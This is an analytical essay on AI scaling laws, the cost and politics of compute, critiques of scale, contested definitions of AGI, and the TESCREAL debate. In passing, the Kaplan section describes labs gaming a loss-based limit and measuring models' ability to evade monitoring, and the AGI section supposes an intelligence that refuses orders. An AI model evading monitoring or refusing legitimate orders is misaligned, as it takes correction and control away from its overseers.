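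Because the exponent is so small, returns diminish steeply. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The model with a loss of 2.3 would improve to 2.05, so the probability it typically gives the right token would rise from 10% to nearly 13%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

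The trend could still attract companies because it held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth fortyfold barely affected the loss, so the design also needed little attention. The researchers advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data.

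In 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann, corrected that advice. It found that laboratories had been building models too large for their data. Parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as much of each. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

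The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, relies on the formula that came out of this work:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *A* and *B* are fitted constants. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, the word after "she ordered a" could be "coffee" or "taxi". Hoffmann's team put the floor at 1.69. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99 and Chinchilla about 1.94. That difference is less than 3% of the total loss but about 19% of the part above the floor, which is the only part a better model can remove. Because of the floor, no amount of scale could halve Chinchilla's loss. The million-fold figure from the 2020 law is an extrapolation, and Kaplan's team expected the curve to flatten somewhere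 above zero.

Both laws predict the loss of a model trained by a given method, but not what the model will be able to do. Forecasting AGI from a scaling law therefore requires a second relation that connects loss to ability. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

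### Why companies pay for diminishing returns

Belief in scale is older than the scaling law, and in *AI's Scale* the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) traces it to an interpretation of the history of neural networks. For decades most AI researchers thought neural networks unpromising, and other methods often worked better. Geoffrey Hinton, who had continued to believe in them, later said that he and his colleagues had blamed their algorithms when the trouble was "mainly a question of scale". AlexNet persuaded others in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the neural network in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom and made 40% fewer errors than the best conventional system.

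Sutskever later helped found OpenAI. Altman has said that the founders believed deep learning would keep improving with scale, and he described the strength of that belief as "religious". The 2020 experiments came five years after the company began. According to MacKenzie, the researchers used OpenAI's growing series of models to check a belief that the firm already held.

"Religious" makes the belief sound less reasonable than it was. Many research programmes begin with a conviction that goes beyond the evidence, and the 2020 experiments could have contradicted this one. Still, the order of events shows that the scaling law cannot be the original reason for OpenAI's strategy. Hinton's reading of the history is also too simple. AlexNet needed ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures. To label them, a Stanford team led by Fei-Fei Li had recruited some 49,000 people through an online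 marketplace for small tasks. AlexNet also needed fast chips, which Nvidia had developed for video games.

In February 2025 Altman summed up the scaling laws by saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This goes beyond the 2020 paper, which measured loss and made no claim about intelligence. MacKenzie draws attention to the word "log". If a billion dollars buys a score of 9, ten billion buys 10 and a hundred billion buys 11, so the first extra point costs $9 billion and the second costs $90 billion.

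Companies have kept paying for scale. According to Epoch AI figures cited by MacKenzie, the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, or about tenfold every year and a half. Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. Citigroup put total AI investment for 2025 to 2030 at $7.8 trillion, more than the United States is likely to spend on defence in those years.

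MacKenzie offers two explanations for why companies spend so much on small improvements. The first is that they expect the winner to take nearly everything. If customers all choose the best model, a firm may sensibly pay far more for a slight lead than the lead is worth to any customer, and its rivals have to pay too or drop out. The second is that companies hope small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI or superintelligence. In that case the spending depends directly on a story about the future, because only a very large eventual payoff justifies a $90 billion step.

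MacKenzie adds a detail that fits neither explanation well. In 2025 an image circulated of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan and covering much of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had posted it himself, though MacKenzie had assumed that a critic made it. A company that regarded scale only as a cost would have little reason to show it off. Size is also a signal to investors, recruits and competitors, and a firm may build more than its engineers need in order to send that signal.

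### Growth without redesign

The critics usually use the anthropologist Anna Tsing's definition of scalability. In *On Nonscalability* (2012), she calls a project scalable if it can expand without changing its basic design. Her main example is the sugar plantation that Portuguese colonists developed in Brazil. Planters grew cane from cuttings, so each plant was a copy of the last. The crop came from the other side of the world and had few ties to local species. Planters cleared the land of the plants and people already there. For labour they bought enslaved Africans. Slavers had separated these workers from their kin, and they had no one nearby to shelter them if they ran. Once planters had made the cane, the land and the workers interchangeable, they could repeat the plan on the next stretch of coast.

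Tsing treats scalability as something people have to achieve, and achieving it may harm others. Relationships change those who take part in them, so a planner who needs identical units has to break relationships or keep them out. Tsing also warned that projects that cannot scale may do just as much damage, and she did not conclude that small projects are good.

Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The Myth of AGI*, and Tina Park made a similar argument about technology firms in *Against Scale* (2020). They call the habit of valuing what can grow in this way "scale thinking". An investor asks whether a start-up could serve a million people with much the same software and staff as it needs for a thousand. That is a reasonable question about a product, but people who ask it often enough start to judge problems by it too. A service whose workers know each client by name cannot grow like this, so it looks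 like a failure however much it helps. Writing in the first year of the pandemic, Hanna and Park argued that failures in a disaster are often failures of technological scale. They contrast scale thinking with mutual aid, in which people organise directly to meet each other's needs. Ranjodh Dhaliwal has since taken the question of scale into queer theory.

The pandemic is an awkward example for critics of scale thinking. Neighbours delivered groceries better than any app could have, but they could not have made the billions of identical vaccine doses that factories produced. Scale thinking is a mistake when it rules out help that depends on people knowing each other, but it may be right when the task is the same everywhere.

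Large language models fit Tsing's definition closely in one respect. Under the 2020 law, companies could enlarge a single design and expect it to improve. Engineers cut text into tokens to get interchangeable units, which removes most of what a reader would want to know about who wrote it and for whom. The labelling of ImageNet was similar, since a researcher could hire thousands of people without meeting any of them. The parallel is limited to the design, and nothing in a collection of web text is comparable to slavery.

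Building language models also harms people. Kasy describes low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela who spend their days reading and flagging violent and abusive text from language models. Even a small chatbot would need some of this work if its makers trained it on the open internet. But Kasy notes that firms short of good text have turned to worse sources, which give the workers more to read.

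### One score for groups that disagree

A scaling law has a measure of performance on one axis, and Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, ask whose idea of performance it is. The two Google researchers separate the quality of a model, meaning how well it serves the people it affects, from the score that developers compute as a stand-in. Their argument has four steps:

1. A score depends on whose text and judgements are in the test data.
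2. A larger dataset takes in more groups of people.
3. Groups can disagree about what a good answer is.
4. So the more the data grow, the greater the risk that one score hides such a disagreement.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot advises people on family quarrels. Group A thinks good advice is frank, and group B thinks good advice respects the wishes of the oldest relatives. The company's first users came from group A, so the company scores every answer by A's standard. It then trains a larger model, which gives franker advice.

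| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers by A's standard | 70% | 90% |
| Good answers by B's standard | 60% | 40% |
| Average, each group by its own standard, if A has 80% of users | 68% | 80% |
| The same average if A has 50% of users | 65% | 65% |

The company reports a gain of 20 points. As long as most users come from group A, users also gain on average, although those in group B are worse off. If the product spreads until half its users come from group B, the average gain disappears. The company's score still shows a 20-point gain because it never measured group B's standard.

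The example shows that this can happen, but we need evidence to know how often it does. Diaz and Madaio cite surveys in which language models' answers were closer to average opinion in the United States, Canada and Australia than to opinion elsewhere. They also cite the "curse of multilinguality", the finding that a model with limited capacity gets worse at every language as its makers add more, and that languages with little text suffer most. MacKenzie reports that much of the Maltese on the web is bad machine translation. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language technology, told him that a model trained on all the Maltese on the web does much worse than one trained on a careful selection of it.

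Some of this evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If languages compete because the model has too little capacity, a larger model relieves the problem. Kaplan's team also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, and found that loss on this text improved roughly in step with loss on the training distribution. A model can also give different people different answers, so it need not choose between A and B if it can detect which users want deference, and more capable models are better at picking up such cues. The objection is hardest to answer where one decision applies to everyone, such as which requests a chatbot refuses or how a platform moderates speech.

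The title of Diaz and Madaio's paper, "Scaling Laws Do Not Scale", overstates their argument. Disagreement over what counts as good advice does not change how loss falls with scale, because loss measures only prediction. They also describe performance as growing "superlinearly" with data, when the power law has sharply diminishing returns. But they are right that a company must ask the people concerned before concluding from a fall in loss that the model got better for everyone.

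### Who controls the inputs?

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker brought together the economic objections to scaling in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). They argue that scaling is unsustainable, both financially and in its energy use, because the demand for compute grows faster than performance. They also argue that many useful problems do not need large models, that the focus on scale draws effort away from applications such as health and education, and that the expense concentrates decisions about AI in a few hands.

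Kasy adapts Marx's "means of production" into "the means of prediction" to explain why concentration matters. He defines an AI system as one that maximises some measurable objective. He thinks the worst conflicts arise when a system achieves its objective, though public debate tends to concern systems that miss theirs. If an employer uses a program to filter out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, the employer and the applicants will disagree about whether it should exist, even if it works perfectly. The objective is chosen by the people who control the inputs, which Kasy lists as data, compute, expertise and energy. Since about 2020 the pursuit of scale has made those inputs so expensive that, in his view, no non-commercial group can compete.

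This argument is incomplete, because the scaling law alone does not concentrate power. Diminishing returns usually protect small competitors. Under the 2020 formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only 12% higher. If that difference hardly matters, a university could build something nearly as good for a tenth of the price. If it matters a great deal, large firms have a good reason to spend. The criticism that scaling is wasteful therefore conflicts with the criticism that it concentrates power, since the first depends on small differences in loss being unimportant and the second on their being important.

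Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker make both charges, and the two can both be true. A small lead could decide which company wins the market without doing much for the public, just as two shops can spend heavily on advertising and end up with the same customers between them. This was MacKenzie's first explanation for the spending. It works if models are nearly interchangeable, but not if the better model can do things the other cannot.

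Kasy also argued that the supply of text was running out and that the industry's responses, including using more computation each time a user asks a question, would not overcome the shortage. Sutskever had said much the same, calling data "the fossil fuel of AI". If a shortage of text were the main limit on progress, the loss should have been falling more slowly by 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found the reverse in OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures do not separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute, but they give little sign that OpenAI was running out of data to learn from.

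Kasy's argument about control does not depend on that forecast and may be stronger without it, because a technology that keeps improving gives its owners more to decide.

### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

The best reply to the economic critics is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. The evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, loss fell by less than a quarter and perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, so someone who saw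 only these figures would not expect such a large gain in ability.

A small drop in average loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict and even a weak model gets them right. A few have to be worked out, such as the number after "so the total is". Suppose that one token in a hundred is of this kind, and that a new model gives the right one a probability of 90% where the old model gave it 10%. The new model can do sums that the old one could not, and its loss on those tokens is 0.11 instead of 2.30. Averaged over the whole text, however, the loss drops by only 0.022, which is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026.

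MacKenzie's logarithm therefore cannot show that further spending is a waste. Nor can the complaint that compute grows faster than performance, unless the critic defines performance and explains why equal gains in it are equally valuable. Equal gains can differ in value, because someone who needs a correct proof has no use for one that is 90% right.

But the same data also show that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which complicates the reply. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The most important of those stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for doing them well.

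Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, took up this point in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 set out these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

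The first drawback of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1, an early model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o1's successor, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

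The second is that a laboratory could get under the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as good. The third is that a limit on this stage of training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

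Pachocki answers the first point by arguing that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives one estimate of how far this holds, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose at 52% of the pace of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, about half of recent progress came from something other than improvement in the quantity that the scaling law describes.

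Kaplan's argument only partly supports the critics. It weakens the claim that companies need only buy more compute to make the progress the scaling curve predicts. OpenAI's engineers had to find a new way of training to get from GPT-4o to o3, so that progress was not scalable in Tsing's sense. Altman's "deep learning worked" leaves out that redesign. The argument also supports a warning from Diaz and Madaio that has little to do with culture. They warned that a measure changes people's behaviour once something depends on it, as when teachers teach to the test. Kaplan, who did more than any other researcher to make loss the industry's standard measure, predicts this effect in the second and third drawbacks.

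This weakens the argument that AI will stall because scaling has diminishing returns or because training text has run out. AI ability rose sharply for nearly three years while the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped rising, and the loss curve has not been flat since early 2026.

Kaplan's evidence leaves Kasy's position on control mostly intact. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, and it needs large numbers of practice tasks with reliable rewards, known as environments. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and nobody can gather them from the public web as earlier laboratories gathered text. A change of method can therefore change which inputs are scarce without making them more widely available.

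### Voters and data centres

Kasy lists energy as an input, and companies also need land, water and permission to build. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require reviews of certain developments.

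In 27 of the 40 results, voters approved measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums. In the other 13, they rejected measures that favoured the industry, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Some measures were more precise. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, exempted small projects but now require a developer to win a vote for any project that takes up over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water a day.

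Twenty megawatts is small by the industry's standards. MacKenzie describes a gas-fired plant under construction at Homer City, Pennsylvania, one of many that companies are building in the United States to meet demand from data centres. It will generate 4.4 gigawatts, which is 220 times the Grove City threshold and slightly more than all of Scotland needs at its winter peak.

The results are good evidence of conflict over the physical size of AI, but much weaker evidence of what voters think about AGI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, and points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these issues for years. A voter can oppose a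 nearby data centre because of electricity costs and still want better AI. The places that voted were also not typical. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised around the issue. Nine of the measures were non-binding.

Still, the votes support part of the argument made by Tsing and by Hanna and Park. A developer can replace one town with another that has a similar price, power supply and distance from a fibre-optic cable, but residents have wells, electricity bills and neighbours in a particular town. The AI Now Institute complained that talk of AGI reduces such people to bystanders. A local ballot gave them authority over an input that AI companies need, and they could use it without winning an argument about the future of intelligence.

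How much this slows the growth of compute depends on where the projects go next. If a company that loses a vote in Ohio can build the same data centre in the next county or state, the bans will shift the burdens to other people but hardly affect the models. If enough places refuse, companies will have to pay towns more, accept smaller sites or get more out of each chip. The first sign would be a change in the terms they offer, such as the financial guarantees that voters in Perry, Ohio, now require when developers of the largest data centres want certain tax incentives.

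## What picture of people does "general intelligence" carry?

The ballot measures in Ohio and elsewhere were about land, power and water, but no comparable procedure exists for deciding what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most definitions in use come from people who build AI or invest in it. Critics object that defining AGI cannot be purely technical, because whoever defines it has to decide which human abilities count, whose version of them is the standard, and who judges the result.

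### Which abilities count?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) bases this objection on the idea of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates something. A doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about a body but also relies on a view of how bodies ought to work. Similarly, people call behaviour intelligent partly because they approve of it. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

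People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a hidden factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect the main objections to *g*. Stereotypes and teachers' expectations affect some groups' scores more than others'. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, can show that a single cause would explain the pattern, but it cannot rule out other combinations of causes. Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that the idea was circular because it defined intelligence as whatever the tests test. A few AI researchers have looked for an equivalent of *g* in machines' scores, and they inherit these problems.

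Most definitions of AGI don't use *g*, but they still involve a choice about what to count. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Suppose the people of a small town do 40 hours of desk work at $40 an hour, 30 hours of manual work at $20 an hour and 30 hours of unpaid care for children and parents. A system that can do all the desk work and nothing else does 73% of the town's work by wages, 57% by paid hours and 40% by all hours. Whether it does "most" of the work depends on whether unpaid care counts.

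Other definitions differ on whether general intelligence requires physical abilities. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Morris's team wanted a common language for comparing systems and preferred abilities that researchers can measure, but making coffee is no harder to score than writing an essay. The team also rejected purely economic definitions on the ground that people value other things. This is reasonable, but it is a value judgement in a framework that began as neutral terminology.

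Definitions also differ over whose intelligence a machine has to match. Most benchmarks test one model working alone, whereas Bostrom also compares machines with the combined problem-solving of all humanity. Definitions treat goals differently too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a machine that efficiently turned the world into paperclips would count as highly intelligent. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence could include working out which goals are worth having. A machine with that ability might refuse good orders as well as bad ones, and many people who worry about AI would prefer an obedient one.

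The usual picture also puts every mind on one line, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions that ordering and points out that forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence depend on it. Those forecasts also require a measure of the distance between minds on the line, because ranks alone don't give a rate of growth.

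A value-laden concept can still pick out something real. Doctors disagree about where health ends, but not about whether a man with pneumonia is ill. The disputes over AGI matter most for systems that meet some definitions and fail others. They matter less as systems improve, because a machine that could do everything on everyone's list would be AGI by any of the definitions. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to facts. *Unsocial Intelligence* asks why those abilities were less important than translation or programming. That was a good question in 2023, but models now produce new mathematics, and they got there without anyone settling what "general" means.

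### More judges

Since the choices are unavoidable, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to make them, and to allow several conceptions of machine intelligence at once. They like Blair Attard-Frost's conception, which treats intelligence as something an agent performs in a particular setting, before particular judges. On that account, a tutoring program might be intelligent in one school and useless in another. They admit that researchers would then find it harder to compare systems.

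They do not think it is enough for experts to publish their assumptions. They compare this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries submitted 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers. A government without specialists in carbon accounting gains little from access to the method. They would rather use elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people hears evidence and debates it, than put every question to a referendum.

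This argument draws on an idea from the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, that democracy is itself a form of intelligence. Anderson's example is the economist Bina Agarwal's study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had work to do at home. Excluding women was unfair and also made the groups worse at looking after the forests.

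The example supports wider participation in decisions about what to build and where to use it. It is less clear what an assembly would do with the term "AGI". A hundred citizens could make a binding decision on whether a hospital may replace its night nurses, but a company could ignore their definition of AGI.

### Should AGI be the field's goal?

A year later Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors drew a practical conclusion. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI makes a bad guiding goal because it worsens six "traps" in how researchers choose what to work on:

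- Illusion of consensus: researchers use one term for different goals and think they agree.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes claims hard to refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives select a goal that lacks scientific or social merit.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
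- Normalized exclusion: the field gets used to leaving out people and disciplines that might have set other goals.

They recommend specific goals, several of them at once, and a wider group of people to choose them.

In one example of the second trap, a research team said that a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to their visual context. The team did not define imagination, so no result could have proved the claim wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem while still pursuing AGI by saying in advance what would count against a claim.

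As an example of the goal lottery, the position paper cites the decades in which most researchers neglected neural networks, partly because gatekeepers favoured other programmes. This history is a fair warning against concentrating all research on language models now. But Hinton and the founders of OpenAI persisted because of a conviction they could not yet justify, and a committee that insisted on specific, well-supported goals might have refused to fund them. Vague goals have a mixed record, and the paper's example is evidence both for and against them.

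Generality debt is the trap that has held up best. The term adapts "technical debt", the extra work programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut. The success of general models increases this debt, because the same model can draft a will, mark an exam and advise a patient without its makers having to decide what standard it should meet in each case. The solicitor, teacher or nurse who receives the product often has to make that decision instead.

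### Seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres make a more hostile charge. In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, they trace the race for AGI to eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to the question of how AGI became a dominant goal. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies, which Globaia describes along these lines:

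| Ideology | Central idea | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to outgrow their biological limits | Julian Huxley's essay, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can expand without limit, with free markets leading the way | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity | The word itself, 1991 |
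| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about | The LessWrong forum, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Work at Oxford, late 2010s |

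Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, not the older philosophical school. The seven ideologies are also less varied than their number suggests. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations on transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies belong together, that they descend from eugenics, that eugenic attitudes survive in them, and that they drive AGI research. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop pursuing AGI and build systems with a defined purpose.

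The main argument for treating the seven ideologies together is that the same people appear under several of them. Globaia lists Bostrom under four and Yudkowsky under three. Critics usually reply that the grouping also includes people who oppose each other. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Yudkowsky, who would halt AI research, and Andreessen, who would speed it up. But the essay concedes that their disagreement depends on shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. It compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

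The TESCREAL concept is useful in the same way as "liberal democracy", which helps to explain American politics to a stranger but not to predict how a particular senator will vote. Asterisk complains that Torres often infers individuals' beliefs from the shared assumptions. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count as "TESCREALists". This makes the thesis more accurate, but it means critics have to show what each person believes before blaming them for it.

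Some later work skips that step. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the thesis to anti-Blackness in AI safety, argues that fear of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI first rather than stopping them. That fits Elon Musk, who founded xAI three months after signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but not Yudkowsky or his institute.

### What can a eugenic origin show?

Some of the links to eugenics are well documented. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and California used forced sterilisation from 1909 to 1979. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after he gave transhumanism its name. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and members worried that the press might call them neo-Nazis. The historical link is much weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty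 and which transhumanists joined later.

*Against TESCREALISM* replies that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from, and asks whether a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist must be one too. The reply is decisive for factual claims. Galton also developed regression, a statistical method that sociologists use to study racism, and its origin does not make their results wrong.

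Values are a harder case, because no experiment can show that they are right. Suppose the great-great-grandfather passed down two beliefs, that clever people matter more than others and that sick children should get medicine. If a descendant holds the first belief only because the family always has, learning about the sterilisations removes the only reason for holding it. It gives no reason to doubt the second, which people with very different ancestors accept on other grounds. People can therefore use a value's origin to decide whether to examine it, but the origin doesn't settle whether the value is right.

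The question here is which wrongs of eugenics recur. Twentieth-century eugenicists used state force, relied on false claims about race and heredity, and ranked people's worth by their supposed intelligence. The newer ideas that Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics treat genetic enhancement as a personal choice, so state force is mostly absent. That choice can still put pressure on disabled people, but it is far less coercive than a sterilisation order. *Whose Safety?* focuses on the ranking of people. It argues that the bundle depends on early eugenicists' ideas of IQ, and that the "humanity" its proponents promise to save leaves out Black and marginalised people.

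There is real but patchy evidence that the habit of ranking people by intelligence survives. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points and only people above 120 could gain any. Her account is stronger evidence than Huxley's career because it concerns how people in the movement recently considered judging one another. But it does not support the claim in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that longtermism is "eugenics on steroids", which would require evidence that such attitudes are common among longtermists and shape what they do.

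### Longtermism and people alive now

Arithmetic can also produce a ranking of people, without anyone despising anyone. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler, 2024) takes the premises of longtermism from the philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, and that we have a duty to benefit them. The conclusion depends mostly on the numbers. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves suggested that 10^45 people could live in the Milky Way. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The cut is 10^−20 and the benefit is 10^20 lives, so the claim needs an expected 10^40 future lives. The argument for putting spending on AI ahead of the sea wall used the same multiplication, with cures instead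 of unborn people.

*Eigenism* (2026) quotes Greaves and MacAskill's claim that we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first hundred or even thousand years. Globaia's version drops "in the first instance" and "often", which makes the claim sound more absolute, but Greaves and MacAskill's next sentence, which reduces short-run effects to "little more than tie-breakers", is already strong. *Eigenism* objects that such impartiality asks people to trade the relationships they are looking after for "a hypothetical headcount". Queer theorists object more broadly to politics done for future people.

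Kessler's most uncomfortable evidence is a passage by Nick Beckstead, who later ran a longtermist fund for Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2013 Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. He was comparing the knock-on effects of saving lives and did not claim that poor people are worth less in themselves, though that distinction might not comfort a mother in a poor country whose child was given lower priority.

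Asterisk argues that longtermists mostly do not act on such conclusions, and that big funders divide their money between present and future people. It adds that the fear of AI rarely depends on tiny probabilities or distant centuries. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to worry about people already alive. Kessler objects that longtermists such as MacAskill and Toby Ord rank climate change below AI because it is unlikely to cause extinction. Asterisk replies that Ord puts the chance of climate change causing extinction at one in a thousand, which would justify far stricter climate policy than any government has. Kessler also reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $480 million to causes it labels longtermist. A critic would need to know where that money would otherwise have gone before concluding that poor people lost out.

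Critics also apply the label "longtermist" too freely. Belsunces Gonçalves says Andreessen turns AI development into a longtermist obligation, because he calls any delay that costs lives "a form of murder". But Andreessen is talking about deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. These people could die next year, so someone with no interest in the far future could accept his argument.

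### From the founders to the research

The thesis also holds that these ideologies drive AGI research, and the evidence for this is good for the early years. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million, and he backed DeepMind's founders after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Legg, one of those founders, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel in 2002. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. Some of the other links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

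Since ChatGPT's release, investors who want a return have put far larger sums into the laboratories. Torres grants that profit is part of the explanation. The ideologies explain who started the laboratories better than who pays for them now, and neither ideology nor profit explains why a particular biologist uses a model to study proteins. A judgement on that research has to rest on what it does, who controls it and whom it harms.

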